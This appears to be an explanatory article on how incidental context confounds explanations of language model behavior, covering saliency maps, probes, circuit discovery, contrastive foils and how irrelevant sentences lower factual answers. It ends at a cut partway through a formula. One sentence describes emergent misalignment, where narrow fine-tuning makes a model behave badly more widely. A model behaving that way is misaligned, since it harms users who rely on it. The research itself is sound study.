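# Incidental context as a confound in explaining language model behavior

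## What is being explained, and what counts as incidental context

In research on how language models work, incidental context is anything that accompanies a behavior in a prompt or training text but is not what the researcher is asking about. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chatbot refuses certain requests, and collects a hundred requests that it refused. Many of them will share a topic, and some may share a layout or a stock phrase. Refusal is the target behavior, and the topic is incidental context. The topic is also a confound because it varies together with refusal in this collection, so the data fit an explanation based on topic as well as one based on refusal. An explanation built from these requests can therefore end up describing the topic, and checking its accuracy on similar requests will not reveal the mistake.

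### How a language model computes its output

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks of stacked layers. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute are called activations.

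In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described these layers in a way that many researchers now use. Each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream.

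Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. For position i, a head adds

W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

to the stream, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The weights Aᵢⱼ determine how much position i draws on each position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy. The heads in a layer run side by side and add their results independently, so an experimenter can zero out one head and leave its neighbors running. Layers also contain multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately.

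At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives each token's probability.

The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding measures how much the logit would rise or fall if the embedding changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the input tokens, so they take little compute. Deleting a word is a larger change, though, so the gradients may not predict its effect.

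### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency score is a number for each prompt token, which people read as that token's contribution to the prediction. The most literal way to compute it is erasure, which means removing the token, running the model again and measuring how far the prediction falls. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, write this as q(y | x) − q(y | x without token i), where q is the model's output for the predicted token y given the prompt x. Erasure takes a separate run for every token, so researchers often approximate it with gradients. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) similarly defines influential tokens as those whose removal would substantially change what the model generates.

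A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the text, such as the tense of the main verb. High accuracy shows that the classifier can extract the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, recommends testing whether the model uses the property with causal approaches, in which the researcher intervenes on the model.

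Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. Researchers run a model on two prompts and store the activations. For example, one prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary", and the other might use different names. They then run the model again on one of the prompts, replacing a single activation with the one stored from the other, and measure how much the answer changes. This test cannot reveal the effect of anything the two prompts have in common, so the choice of the second prompt partly determines the result. After repeating the swap for many components and many prompts, researchers keep the components and connections with the largest average effects. They call this subgraph the circuit for the task and claim that it performs most of the computation for the task, which they check by testing whether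 the circuit preserves the behavior on its own.

An influence score estimates how much one training example, rather than part of the prompt, changed the model's output on a chosen text, called the query. Researchers could measure this directly by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. Doing so for millions of documents would take too much compute, so they approximate the effect, usually with gradients. A high score implies that the model's output on the query would have been noticeably different if it had been trained without that example.

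### Incidental to which question?

Whether part of a text is incidental depends on the question being asked. The lettered options of a multiple-choice item are incidental to whether a model knows the capital of Australia, but they may be the main thing to study if the question is whether the model can recognize an exam. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) builds this dependence into its account of invariance tests, which change a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" and check whether the output changes with it. An analyst with a different question could reasonably test that the output does change.

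Confounds also depend on the data. The same survey describes datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Negation words are associated with contradictions in the crowdsourced datasets, but not in text written under more natural conditions. A word like "not" is therefore a confound in one dataset and harmless in another, even for the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the more general point that whether the evidence singles out one explanation depends on the queries, the candidate explanations and the behavior of interest, as well as on the model.

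*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists what a researcher must specify before interpreting a saliency score, including the output to explain, what to hold constant, and which tokens may receive credit. Even a choice that seems minor can change the rankings. When Nguyen scored the same prompts for the same predicted token, once using its logit and once using its log probability, the two rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.57.

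### Three situations that look alike

Incidental context can mislead a researcher in different ways, which need different fixes. The context may have no effect on the output, but the researcher credits it with one. It may change the output, in which case the explanation is correct but answers a different question from the one the researcher asked. Or it may change which internal mechanism produces the output, even if the answer stays the same.

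Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover a feature from a model's representations even when the model does not rely on that feature for its task. They trained small sentence encoders, older in design than transformers, on natural language inference, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from the encoders' representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did about equally well on encoders trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the encoders started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

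Incidental context can also confound training data attribution. In one test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), scores based on the usual training loss were highest on irrelevant item names inside a document that should have ranked near the top but came 1,499th out of 1,500. Methods probably differ in how prone they are to this. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 models to follow hidden decision rules over named input fields. They found that gradients tracked the fields that drove the decision, while other readouts mostly reflected each field's identity and value.

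It is sometimes unclear whether a token is incidental. In Nguyen's measurements on 120 short factual questions, the tokens of the chat template (the fixed markers around each message) received 36% of the total credit, more than the 25% that went to the question itself. Much of the template's share went to a start token with no content. Attention heads send attention to this token when it isn't needed elsewhere, so removing the token might well disturb the output, and the only way to find out is to remove it.

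Even when removing a piece of context changes the output, identifying that context may not answer the reader's question. Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Common saliency methods attribute the output mostly to "from", which is correct in that "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But this doesn't explain why the model wrote "barking" and not "walking", which requires a method that compares those two outputs.

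Nguyen describes the same mistake with text the model itself produced. Asked to translate "The dog is black" into French, a model writes "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" deserve credit for helping to predict "noir" as the next token, but "black" accounts for the meaning of "noir". In the measurements on factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit. When Nguyen held those words fixed and allowed credit only to the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. A more accurate saliency method would not have helped anyone who misread the original map, since the map already showed accurately which words helped to predict the next token.

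A change of mechanism is harder to notice because the model may still give the right answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares how GPT-2 Small processes sentences like the one about Mary and John when only the order of the names differs. Similar information passes through a different attention head in each order. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, mapped how the small model Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. The circuits for the 64 combinations of lengths fell into roughly five families. That count depends on how similar circuits must be to be grouped together. With a looser threshold Sun found a single family, and with the strictest one no two combinations matched.

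*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this more broadly, using variants of four standard tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or domain. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred both ways, meaning that the circuit from each variant also accounted for the model's behavior on the other. Some of these differences are hard to call incidental, since adding a third person to the sentence arguably creates a new task. The changes made no difference in the sequence-completion task, where all nine pairs transferred both ways.

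There is also evidence that different prompts share much of the same mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that two prompting styles share, on average, 73% of the attention heads specific to a type of task. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that when a model falls into repeating itself, some heads are active for every kind of prompt and others for only one kind. So rewording a prompt probably changes only part of the mechanism. A circuit averaged over many prompts will not separate the shared parts from the prompt-specific ones, even if it reproduces the model's answers well.

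### Minimal pairs and crossed designs

The most direct way to isolate a property is to use a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in that property. Linguists have long used such pairs. BLiMP, the dataset Yin and Neubig drew their tests from, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Any difference in how a model processes these two sentences must come from the pronoun's gender.

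Strict pairs are harder to write than they look. Another BLiMP pair, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", tests grammatical number, but the second sentence also introduces gender. Strict pairs are even harder to write for a behavior like refusal, because a prompt that the model refuses and one that it answers usually differ in several ways.

A crossed design requires only that the target property and one suspected confound occur in every combination. Other features can vary freely. Suppose a researcher uses 200 prompts to train a probe to detect refusal, without crossing refusal with topic. The model refuses all 100 chemistry prompts and answers all 100 cooking prompts. The probe scores 100% on new prompts of the same two kinds, but it would get that score whether it detects refusal or chemistry.

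The researcher now gathers 50 prompts for each of the four combinations, including chemistry homework that the model answers and a request for a poisonous recipe that it refuses. If the probe detects chemistry, the results look like this:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 50 of 50 right | 0 of 50 right |
| Cooking | 0 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right |

The chemistry detector is right on 100 of the 200 prompts, or 50%. A probe that detected refusal would still score 100%. The individual cells matter as much as the average, because a probe that guessed at random would also average 50%, but with about 25 right in every cell. Partial overlap between topic and refusal is more misleading than complete overlap. If the model had answered 10 of the original chemistry prompts and refused 10 of the original cooking prompts, the chemistry detector would have scored 90% on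 that set, and most people would have taken it for a decent refusal probe with a little noise.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a real case of this problem. Some researchers train probes to tell whether a model saw a text during training, comparing texts from before a certain date with later ones. The two groups also differ in topic and style, and on several such benchmarks a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart well. More data of the same kind won't help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument using sentiment and topic, which no method can recover separately if they always change together.

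Filling in the missing combinations can also show that a well-supported suspicion is wrong. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method that scores attention heads for social bias. The method used questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted a response as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined or hedged. Picking a group takes fewer words than declining, so unfair responses tended to be shorter. On one model, Alam's map of head scores correlated at −0.95 with a map based on response length alone, which made length look like the true explanation.

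Alam then added instructions to answer briefly or at length, which produced the long unfair and short fair responses that the data had lacked. Among the brief answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score, but this is weak evidence by itself because answers of about ten tokens hardly vary in length. The comparison across all four prompt styles is stronger evidence. The score's correlation with length was negative under some prompts and positive under another, while its correlation with the fairness label was positive under all four, ranging from 0.39 to 0.78. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score, more than length and label together.

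The fairness label is also confounded with whether a response names a group. Under Alam's labelling rule, a response can be unfair only if it names one of the groups, and the label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of the 60 brief answers. Telling whether the heads respond to unfairness or only to the name would require unfair responses that name no group, which the rule does not allow.

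## Saliency: which words in the prompt get credit for a prediction

Minimal pairs and crossed designs isolate a behavior by varying the prompt. A saliency map usually explains a single prompt, so the comparison has to vary something else. The best-known solution is to compare outputs by asking why the model predicted one word rather than another.

### Erasure and gradient scores

Erasure methods differ in how they remove a token from the input. Yin and Neubig set the token's embedding to zero. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, replace the token with a padding token, a meaningless filler. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the token as unknown, and compares the probability of the response given the actual prompt with its probability when that position could hold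 any token in the vocabulary. Zeros and padding make the input unlike ordinary text, so some of the change in the output may come from that rather than from the loss of the token.

For gradient methods, each token's gradient has one entry per dimension of its embedding. Writing gᵢ for the gradient and xᵢ for the embedding of token i, the two simplest scores are

gradient norm: Σ_d |gᵢ,d|

gradient × input: Σ_d gᵢ,d · xᵢ,d

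where d runs over the dimensions. Take an embedding with only two dimensions, (2, −1), and a gradient of (0.5, 0.3). The gradient norm is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Gradient × input is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, which estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed the same along the way. It is therefore a cheap approximation to Yin and Neubig's version of erasure. The gradient norm measures only sensitivity, and cannot tell a word that raises the logit from one that lowers it.

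In a real network the gradient does change along the way. Integrated gradients, a more careful method, computes it at several points between a baseline x′ and the actual embeddings x, averages the results, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sun and colleagues used m = 10 points and a baseline made entirely of padding tokens.

### Why one word's score mixes several reasons

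Suppose GPT-2 is given the prompt "A report about the Impressionists" and predicts "has" from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Has" fits because it is a verb, is singular, suits the topic, and is common in this kind of writing. A saliency score for "has" adds up a prompt word's effects on all four factors. A researcher who wants to know how the model chose a singular verb may get a score that mostly reflects the other three.

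Scoring raw logits makes the problem worse, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A prompt word that raised every logit by 2 would get a score of 2 for "has" without changing any probability. Scoring the log probability removes this extreme case, but the score still mixes grammar with topic.

Rarity can also inflate a word's score. *TAME* (2026) shows this by scoring tokens in fine-tuning texts, rather than prompts, to find which ones cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material makes a model behave badly more widely. The scores correlated at 0.68 with surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token was under the original model. Many of the top-ranked tokens were overconfident words such as "completely" and "safe", which might have scored highly only because they were unpredictable. To check, *TAME* compares tokens within five bands of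 similar surprisal. In Llama, the overconfident words were overrepresented among high scorers in every band, by factors of 1.03 to 2.18. The lowest factor is barely an effect, but rarity alone wouldn't produce the others.

### Scoring the difference between two words

Yin and Neubig's method, from 2022, names a foil, the word that the model might have predicted instead, and scores the difference between the two logits. For erasure, with target y and foil f, the contrastive score of token i is

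[q(y | x) − q(y | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)]

The gradient versions take the gradient of q(y | x) − q(f | x) and then proceed as before. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so anything that raises both logits equally doesn't change it.

The invented numbers below show how far the logits for "has" and its foil "have" each fall when one word of the prompt is erased.

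| Word erased | Fall for "has" | Fall for "have" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| report | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| about | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Impressionists | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 |

The ordinary scores, in the second column, give the most credit for the singular verb "has" to the plural noun "Impressionists". That word sets the topic and completes a phrase that a verb can follow, but both effects help "have" just as much. They cancel when the score compares "has" with "have", leaving "Impressionists" with only a small pull toward the plural. "Report" then has the highest score, and erasing it would divide the odds of "has" against "have" by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The article "A" rightly keeps some credit too, because it also marks the subject as singular.

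To test the method on real models, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that determines the correct choice. They ranked each sentence's words by saliency. The score is one divided by that word's rank, averaged over sentences, so a method that always ranks it first scores 1. One set of sentences puts a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". On these, gradient × input scored 0.369 for GPT-2, below the 0.494 for random rankings, while the contrastive version scored 0.631.

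On other sentences the foil seemed to do harm, but word position was a confound in the benchmark. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the foil is "mice", the deciding word "this" comes immediately before the prediction. On such sentences ordinary gradient × input scored 0.984 and the contrastive version only 0.507. BLiMP also has a set with an adjective in between, as in "this upset child". There the ordinary score dropped to 0.345, below the random score of 0.401, while the contrastive score was 0.448. The ordinary method had probably done so well on the first set because it tends to credit the last word, whatever it is. Still, the contrastive scores in both sets are only slightly better than random, and contrastive erasure did worse than random when "this" was adjacent (0.352 against 0.437).

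Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. On sentences where GPT-2 had made a mistake, which is when an explanation would be most useful, the figures were 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

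### Taking the logit apart

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compute contrastive scores without erasing anything or taking gradients. Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. The logit of a word w is the dot product of the final stream with a vector U_w that belongs to that word, so each thing a layer added to the stream contributes its own dot product to the logit. The output of an attention layer is itself a sum over the positions it read from. This gives each position j, in each layer, a contribution

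T(xⱼ) · U_w

where T(xⱼ) is what the layer's heads copied from position j. (Researchers call the same calculation direct logit attribution when they apply it to whole heads or layers.) Subtracting the foil's contribution gives the contrastive score.

By the middle layers, the stream at each position also contains information from other positions, so Ferrando and colleagues estimate how much each word contributes to each position and divide the credit accordingly. In their illustration, "Once upon a" leads to "time", with the second position adding 10 to the logit for "time" and the third adding 4. If "upon" makes up half of what is stored at the second position and a quarter at the third, it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

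This method scored 0.949 for GPT-2 Small on the sentences with a distracting noun, while the contrastive versions of gradient × input, erasure and gradient norm scored 0.363, 0.557 and 0.617. The decomposition scored 0.802 without the correction for mixing. For "A report about the Impressionists", the method credited "report", while the older methods credited other words, which differed from method to method. It did worse than the random baseline on sentences such as "Even Danielle also leaves", where "even" rules out the foil "ever". It scored 0.417 on these, compared with 0.599 for the random baseline and 0.785 for gradient norm.

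The decomposition treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not count a word's influence on where the heads attend. It also does not credit prompt words for what the multilayer perceptrons add to the logit.

All these benchmark scores depend on the assumption that the model uses the word a linguist would use. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of Yin and Neubig's sets for this reason. In "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" are plural, and a model could rely on either. A saliency method that credited "many" would score lower even if the model had relied on that word.

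### The foil decides what is incidental

A contrastive explanation cancels anything in the prompt that supports the target and the foil equally, so choosing a foil means deciding what is incidental. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If the foil is "Rome", the word "capital" should mostly cancel, because both cities are capitals, and "France" should get the credit. Changing the foil to "Lyon" should cancel "France" and leave "capital". A researcher studying a model's geographical knowledge could therefore miss the effect of "France" by picking a foil from the same country.

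Yin and Neubig found that which prompt words get credit for a prediction depends on the foil, the alternative word it is compared with. When GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", "dog" got credit against the foil "crying", and "stop" got credit against "walking". In a translation of "You cannot bring your dog here" into French, the ordinary map for "votre" ("your"), which uses no foil, highlighted only English words. Against "ton", the informal form of the same word, the map highlighted the French words "Vous" and "pouvez", which had already made the sentence formal. Yin and Neubig also explained common target words against thousands of foils each and grouped the foils by which prompt words received credit. For "black", one group contained other colors and another contained nationalities, so the prediction has at least two good explanations, which an ordinary map blends.

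Foils are harder to choose for a behavior than for a verb ending. A chatbot's refusal may begin with "I", but so do many of its helpful replies, so contrasting the first tokens would show nothing about refusal. The researcher could contrast whole replies instead, but a refusal and an answer also differ in length, tone and content, so the researcher again faces the difficulty of writing strict minimal pairs, now for outputs. Contrasts between influence scores, which apply the same subtraction to training examples, have the same problem.

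### When the copied answer is missing from the highlights

Sun and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on linguists' expectations. They asked a model a question without context and recorded its answer, then added a passage containing a different answer. For example, one passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model's answer changes to "Ankara", the word must have come from the passage, and a map of influential words should include it. They tested five open models of up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. The passages average about 40 tokens in two of the datasets and about 600 to 700 in the other two.

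Often "Ankara" or its equivalent was not near the top. On single conflicting passages, scored as one divided by the rank of the answer word, integrated gradients had a median of 0.310 and erasure 0.175. Sun and colleagues then examined failures, meaning cases in which the model had copied the answer but none of the five highest-ranked words matched it. They sampled 50 from each dataset and found that the credit had gone to three kinds of words:

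| Where the credit went | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, words like "the", openers like "Fact:" | About a third of failures | Not a main pattern |
| Names and descriptions near the answer | Not a main pattern | About half in one dataset, a third in the other |
| Question words such as "What" or "Who" | About half in one dataset, a quarter in the other | About half in one dataset, a quarter in the other |

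These are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often highlights fail overall. Not all of these highlights are false, either. Without "What is the capital of", the prompt would not have called for a city, and erasing those words may well lower the logit of the answer. But highlighting them does not help a reader who wants to know where the answer came from, which is the same problem as with "has".

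The answer the model gave from memory is a natural foil here. Sun and colleagues use it in a method called MechLight, which finds the attention head that most raises the logit of the actual answer relative to this foil, and highlights the words that head attends to. MechLight had the highest median score on single conflicting passages, 0.345. A simpler method that also reads the attention of a single head averaged 0.147. The gap can't be attributed to the foil alone, because the simpler method searched only the last layer and MechLight searched all of them.

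Locating the answer word is also easier than showing which source the model used. The five highest scores in the passage only partly predict whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. Erasure scores typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight's about 17%. Integrated gradients and the simpler attention method removed only about 9%, even though both do well on standard tests that delete the highlighted words and measure the effect.

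When a long prompt contained two passages, erasure and integrated gradients tended to give more credit to the passage nearer the question, while the two attention-based methods gave more to the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the pattern, so their content was not responsible. Part of the pattern may reflect how the models handle position, but the methods had opposite biases on the same models, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

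### When the prompt repeats itself

Erasure removes one thing at a time, so it can miss a passage's influence when the prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose two passages both give the answer, and the answer's logit is 8 with either or both passages and 2 with neither. Erasing either passage alone changes nothing, so each scores 0, but erasing both lowers the logit by 6. Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added, would give each passage 3.

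Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that scores should not reward repetition, and propose a measure called RISE. It divides the prompt into units, such as a retrieved passage or the user's question, and gives each unit Cᵢ the quantity

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ ; T | all other units)

where T is the model's prediction of the next token. This is conditional mutual information, which is the amount that learning Cᵢ reduces uncertainty about T for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. Dividing each Δᵢ by the sum of them all turns the scores into shares. Mutual information describes how things vary together, so estimating it takes a collection of prompts, and a unit's score can depend on which prompts are in the collection.

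By this definition, an exact duplicate adds nothing, and neither does the original once the duplicate is there. Sengupta and colleagues prove that both get zero, which is awkward for a measure of what the model relied on. It conflicts with their own example of a traveler who gets the same directions from two people, where they say the first person should get most of the credit. They also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but this cannot be true of an exact copy, because the score of the unit it copies drops to zero.

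Erasure and RISE gave very different results on Sengupta and colleagues' example of a prompt with redundant passages. Erasure gave 92% of the credit to the question, 8% to one of the three passages, and none to the other two or to the system instructions. RISE gave the question almost none, the instructions 27%, and the passages 21%, 39% and 12%. Sengupta and colleagues regard the erasure result as an artifact, because removing the question ruins the prompt whatever the passages contain. This is reasonable for comparing passages, but erasure can also compare them if the question is kept fixed and only the passages are scored.

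The broader results give little evidence that RISE outperforms simpler methods. Sengupta and colleagues added duplicates and paraphrases to 20 question-answering prompts, kept cases where the answer stayed the same, and measured how far credit fragmented across the copies. RISE scored 0.50, erasure 0.73 and attention 0.29, where lower is better. RISE's rankings of the units were the least stable of the three, with a correlation of 0.31 between versions of a prompt, compared with 0.81 for erasure. In another test, on 30 prompts for GPT-2, RISE and one-at-a-time erasure scored identically on both metrics, so that test provides no evidence that the conditional measure improved on erasure.

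The test also treats any change in scores as a fault in the explanation if the answer stayed the same. But adding a second copy of a fact makes the first unnecessary for the answer, and a change in scores can correctly reflect that.

### Credit on formatting

The chat template took a large share of the credit in Nguyen's measurements, and researchers differ in how they handle it and other formatting. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes the start token and the markers that open and close each message, holding them fixed while it perturbs the rest. It keeps punctuation, on the grounds that punctuation may play a part in the model's reasoning. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) excludes punctuation to get a clearer ranking of the words, which suits its aim of finding words worth altering in an attack on the model.

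Leaving tokens out is safe only if they play no role that matters to the question, and *What Layers When* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that. It trains small gates inside a model to estimate how much of each layer's computation each token needs, so that the model can skip the rest. The gates gave the start token and punctuation exceptionally high values in all layers, and gave prepositions and articles lower values than content words. If the start token only absorbed spare attention, the gates should have learned to skip it. But gate values don't measure saliency, because a token can be essential to the computation without favoring one answer over another.

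Comparing the answer with a foil could help tell these cases apart, since credit for formatting that supports every answer equally should cancel. If a marker kept its credit after the subtraction, that would suggest the format was affecting which answer the model gave. A researcher who had excluded the marker at the start would have missed this effect.

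## What an irrelevant sentence does to a factual answer

Irrelevant text can change a model's answer as well as attract credit for it. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a competent language model continues with "Berlin". Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed the sentence "Computers are useful" before this prompt and found that the logit of "Berlin" fell by 1.1, although the sentence does not mention Germany or suggest another capital. Other additions had different effects:

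| Type of context | Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (states the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

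The sentence about France probably helps because it shows that the answer should be a capital city. All six figures come from one prompt, and the averages are mostly smaller. Across the study's five models, stating the answer raised its logit by 0.50 to 0.96 on average. Short irrelevant sentences lowered it by 0.38 to 1.45 in four models and raised it by 0.52 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B.

### Distraction and copying

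Earlier research had found that distracting sentences could mislead question-answering systems. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on arithmetic. The test used 100 school math problems that a model could already solve, with one irrelevant sentence added in many variations. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for some fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbor travels to the bus station. Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems when it worked step by step, but only 72% of the altered versions. It solved every variation of only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63%) than when it was on another topic (81%).

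Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, looked for a cause inside the model. They found that models raise the logit of tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones, and called this contextual entrainment. If "Promotion" comes before a question about the color of mangoes, "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer. The probability of such words is typically between 0.001% and 0.1% at first and can grow by a factor of 10 to 100. Entrainment doesn't need a repeated cue, unlike induction, the better-known form of copying in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

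For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues identified 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B as responsible for the distraction. With these heads active, the distracting word ranked about 38th on average among all possible next tokens. Turning them off lowered it to about 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th without the distracting context.

The search returned different heads for each type of fact, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. Zheng and Shi (2026) give reason to doubt this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. Heads they found by searching over a mixture of 19 relations reduced copying about as well as heads found for the relation being tested.

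The effect of model size on this tendency depends on the context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that copying of whole sentences weakened as models grew larger. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost that a random word gave to itself rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

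Copying can make "Berlin" less probable by making "Computers" more probable, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. But this does not explain why the logit of "Berlin" also falls. Niu and colleagues had seen a small fall of this kind after irrelevant or random text, and *The Intrusion Pathway* tries to explain it.

### Measuring the loss

Kukreja and colleagues tested each question with and without a prefix, which is any text placed in front of the question. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL on factual recall and indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Short irrelevant prefixes had about 12 tokens. Long ones were Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens, chosen to exclude the question's subject, its answer and words close in meaning to the answer. In a test of several lengths, the damage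 stopped growing at about 50 tokens.

An answer's margin, its logit minus that of its strongest competitor, is a better guide than the logit alone to whether the answer is at risk of being overtaken, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. In Llama, short irrelevant prefixes lowered the answer's logit by 1.45 but its margin by only 0.28. In Mistral, they lowered the logit by 0.71 and the margin by 0.11. The strongest competitor therefore shared most of the fall in these two models. In Pythia, the logit and the margin both fell by 0.53.

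The result also depends on which irrelevant sentences the researcher picks. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, irrelevant statements raised the correct answer's logit in Pythia-6.9B by 0.38 on average, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues later found. The two studies used different questions and prefixes. Kukreja and colleagues also selected the most damaging sentence for each question by default, which may explain part of the difference. When they chose sentences at random instead, the damage shrank but the same components were involved.

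### What direct logit attribution measures

To find the parts of the model involved, the study relies on direct logit attribution, the calculation that Ferrando and colleagues applied to single words. If o_h is what head h adds to the residual stream at the last position, and u_t is the vector that converts the stream into a logit for token t, then

DLA_h(t) = o_h · u_t

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and a head added (2, 1) to it. If the vector for "Berlin" is (1, 0.5) and the vector for "Munich" is (1, −1), the head's attribution is 2.5 for "Berlin" and 1 for "Munich", a difference of 1.5 in favor of "Berlin".

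The attribution measures how well the head's output lines up with a token's vector. It would equal the head's causal effect only if no later layer responded to that output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws this distinction between a component's direct effect, which is the change in the model's output when everything else stays fixed, and its total effect, which also includes the consequences for later components.

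A head's direct attribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer model that consistently erase what earlier heads wrote, so direct attribution can credit an early head with output that never reaches the end of the model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that removing a head often changes the logit by less than its direct effect would suggest, because later components can compensate for the missing head. Direct attribution can also understate a head's effect. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), some late heads in Gemma had zero direct attribution, yet removing them changed the output because they acted through later multilayer perceptrons.

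*The Intrusion Pathway* shows how large the gap between changes in attribution and changes in the logit can be. After a short irrelevant prefix, the combined attribution of twenty selected heads to the correct answer fell by 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, but the model's actual logit fell by only 0.38. In Llama, the attribution fell by 0.06 and the logit by 1.45. Some of this mismatch may arise because the simple formula leaves out the final normalization step, which rescales the stream.

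### Finding the intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score, averaged over many prompts:

s(h) = average of a_h · max(0, DLA_h(g, no prefix) − DLA_h(g, irrelevant prefix))

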